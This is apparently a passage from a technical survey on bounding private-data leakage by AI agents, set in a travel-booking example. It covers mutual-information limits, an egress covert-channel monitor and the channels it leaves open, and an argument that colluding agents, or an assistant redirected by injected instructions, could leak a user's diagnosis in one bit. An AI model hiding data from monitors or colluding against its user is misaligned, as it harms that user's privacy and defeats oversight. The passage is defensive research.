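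A reply can carry less than its maximum. If the seller already expects a yes nine times out of ten, the answer carries about 0.47 bits on average. It may also have little to do with the secret. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses the standard measure for this, *mutual information*, which is the average number of bits that an output *Y* carries about an input *X*:

> *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

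Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the reply before it arrives, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty left for someone who already knows the secret. If the assistant picks one of eight fares at random, both are three bits, so the reply reveals nothing about the user. A designer who can't tell how a model chooses its replies can still use the maximum, because it depends only on the number of possible replies.

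| Permitted reply | Possible replies | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable" or "too expensive" | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight fares | 8 | 3 bits |
| One of eight fares, or no answer | 9 | About 3.2 bits |
| Which of the next 14 days she is free | 16,384 | 14 bits |
| 100 characters of base64, a common text encoding for files | 64¹⁰⁰ | 600 bits |

An agent's replies can together reveal more than any single reply does. If the user's budget ceiling is one of 1,024 whole-dollar amounts, a seller can find it with ten offers, because each reply of "acceptable" or "too expensive" can halve the remaining range.

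Some of the flow controls described earlier account for how much information an answer can carry. FIDES ranks answer types by this capacity, from yes or no at the bottom to free text at the top. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that even a closed list or a bounded number is a "low-bandwidth channel", so in APPA an answer that passes the format check doesn't automatically become public.

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) go further and propose counting, for each kind of private data, such as payroll data, how many bytes an agent has read and how many bytes it has sent since. They designed this for an agent system at Amazon but haven't implemented it yet. The leak can't exceed the smaller total, because processing data can't add information about it. An agent that reads 64 secret bytes and then sends two 50-byte messages can leak at most 64 bytes.

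The same design includes a way to release very little private data. One agent holds the private data but has no network access, and a second agent has network access but no private data. The second agent brings back a list of options, and the first answers only with the number of its choice. If the list has eight fares, that answer reveals at most three bits, even if the first agent has read the user's entire calendar. This limit doesn't cover private information in the original search request or the options.

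### Blocked runs and slow answers

A missing answer can also reveal information. LLMbda's guarantee, termination-insensitive noninterference, allows each run to reveal one bit through whether it finishes. Garby and colleagues consider a single bit unremarkable, but ten automatic restarts could reveal ten bits, as many as the seller needs to learn the budget ceiling.

The figure of one bit per run also holds only if the program produces no output until it finishes. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed that a program that produces output along the way can satisfy the guarantee and still reveal its whole secret by where it stops. They also proved that an attacker can do no better than a brute-force search of the possible values. That search would take impossibly long for a long random key, but the travel user's ceiling has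 only 1,024 possible values, so this result offers her little protection.

Response time may also leak information. If the assistant answers questions about rooms more slowly whenever it has a health record to consult, the seller might infer that the record exists. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets from FIDES's formal model, and Kravchenko and colleagues exclude covert timing channels from APPA's. TACIT's compiler check doesn't cover timing either.

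### A budget for outgoing messages

Metere's *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) applies Lampson's advice to agents. The monitor is part of Enclawed, a product from Metere's own company. Metere assumes an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send, but not the software around the agent.

All outgoing text passes through one checkpoint. Some stages remove places where data could hide, for example by deleting invisible characters or putting fields in a standard order. Others reword or delay messages. A scanner estimates how many hidden bits each message could carry and subtracts them from that destination's allowance, which refills at a set rate. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

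The account limits how fast hidden data can reach each destination, but only as far as the scanner can estimate that rate. It doesn't limit what a message states openly, although a separate stage blocks passwords and values marked as sensitive. An ordinary choice among eight fares can carry three bits of hidden data, but it probably wouldn't look suspicious, so those bits might never be counted. An airline and a hotel with the same owner could also have separate accounts, which would let the owner receive more hidden data than one account allows.

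To test the monitor, Metere built 15 tools that hide data in text, images, audio or message timing, along with decoders to recover it. Metere then measured the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits. When every stage enforced its rules, none of the data hidden in text got through. The default settings, which are meant to avoid disrupting normal messages, reduced the amount of hidden data that text could carry by 60.2% on average. Four of the text methods still worked perfectly under those settings, although the monitor flagged every attempt.

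Even with full protection, brightness remained open as one image channel. The monitor can't remove differences in brightness without ruining the images, so it limits them to eight levels, which can still leak up to three bits per image.

The 100% reduction applies only to the text methods that Metere tested. An attacker could try others, and Metere acknowledges that some ways of hiding data in text are provably undetectable. The monitor therefore rewrites messages instead of relying on detection alone. The agent can still leak at least one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

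Full enforcement can also alter or cancel legitimate messages, such as a formatted table or an attached file. The scanner is designed to overestimate hidden capacity, so a random-looking booking reference could use up part of the account. Closing the timing channel requires the monitor to release messages at a constant rate, which slows the conversation. Rounding the sending times was less disruptive but left about a fifth of that channel open. Metere didn't measure how many legitimate tasks agents still complete under full enforcement, so it's unclear how much it would hinder a travel assistant.

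### When one bit is enough

A limit on bits protects some secrets much better than others. The table shows what a seller would still not know after learning three well-chosen bits about each secret, assuming all values were equally likely at first.

| Secret | Possible values at first | Values left after three bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-digit passport number | 1 billion | 125 million |
| Budget ceiling | 1,024 | 128 |
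| Whether she has a particular illness | 2 | 1 |

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this difference becomes critical when the sender can reason about what to leak. A conventional program is not particularly likely to leak the most damaging part of a customer's record. Two reasoning agents might choose that part, perhaps without discussing it. Because they share general knowledge about the world, both may independently settle on the same fact, such as whether the customer has a certain diagnosis. The channel then only has to carry the answer, which takes one bit, so enforcing the limit on leakage no longer limits the harm.

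According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions is met:

- The sender is not strategic, meaning that it doesn't reason about which fact to send.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the *entropy* of the most harmful fact, which is the average number of bits needed to convey it.

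The third condition is easy to meet for a passport number, which takes about 30 bits, but very hard to meet for a diagnosis. If one traveller in a hundred has the illness, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits, because the answer is nearly always no. Even a channel with a capacity of a tenth of a bit would be too large. The entropy is an average over all travellers, and a leaked answer would still fully reveal the diagnosis of a traveller who has the illness.

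The note reports no experiments. It cites studies in which language models settled on shared conventions in coordination games, but those studies don't show agents picking out damaging facts about a customer. Schroeder de Witt also acknowledges that it isn't a new idea that the amount of information leaked can differ from the harm it causes. Researchers in *quantitative information flow*, the study of how much information programs leak, already weigh leaks by their value to an attacker. Existing methods require an analyst to specify in advance which fact is most valuable, and the note adds that agents may decide this for themselves.

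The argument doesn't exactly fit an honest travel assistant, which has no reason to help the seller. An injected instruction could change that, and the attacker could then name the fact to leak. But even an honest assistant can reveal the most damaging bit if the seller chooses the question. If the seller asks whether the guest needs space for medical equipment, a one-bit answer reveals something about her health. So in a negotiation, the first condition is enough only if the designer also restricts what the seller can ask. Lampson's service owner had less influence because he only received a bill.

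Schroeder de Witt also argues that more capable monitors won't restore the link between leakage and harm, because they mainly help detect and reduce channel capacity. That seems too pessimistic about defenders in general. They can also identify the most damaging facts and keep them from the assistant, though a seller may still guess a diagnosis from a request for a step-free room.

A fixed routine can't choose during a booking which fact would do the most harm, so it seems to meet the first condition. But whoever writes a hostile program can build in that choice beforehand, and whoever writes a protocol document can do so openly by including a yes-or-no field for a medical condition.

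A designer can inspect a routine before it runs and restrict what it receives. If a routine that picks one of eight fares receives only those fares, the user's free dates and her budget ceiling, its choice can reveal up to three bits about her dates and budget. The choice can't reveal anything about her health beyond what those dates and that budget already imply.
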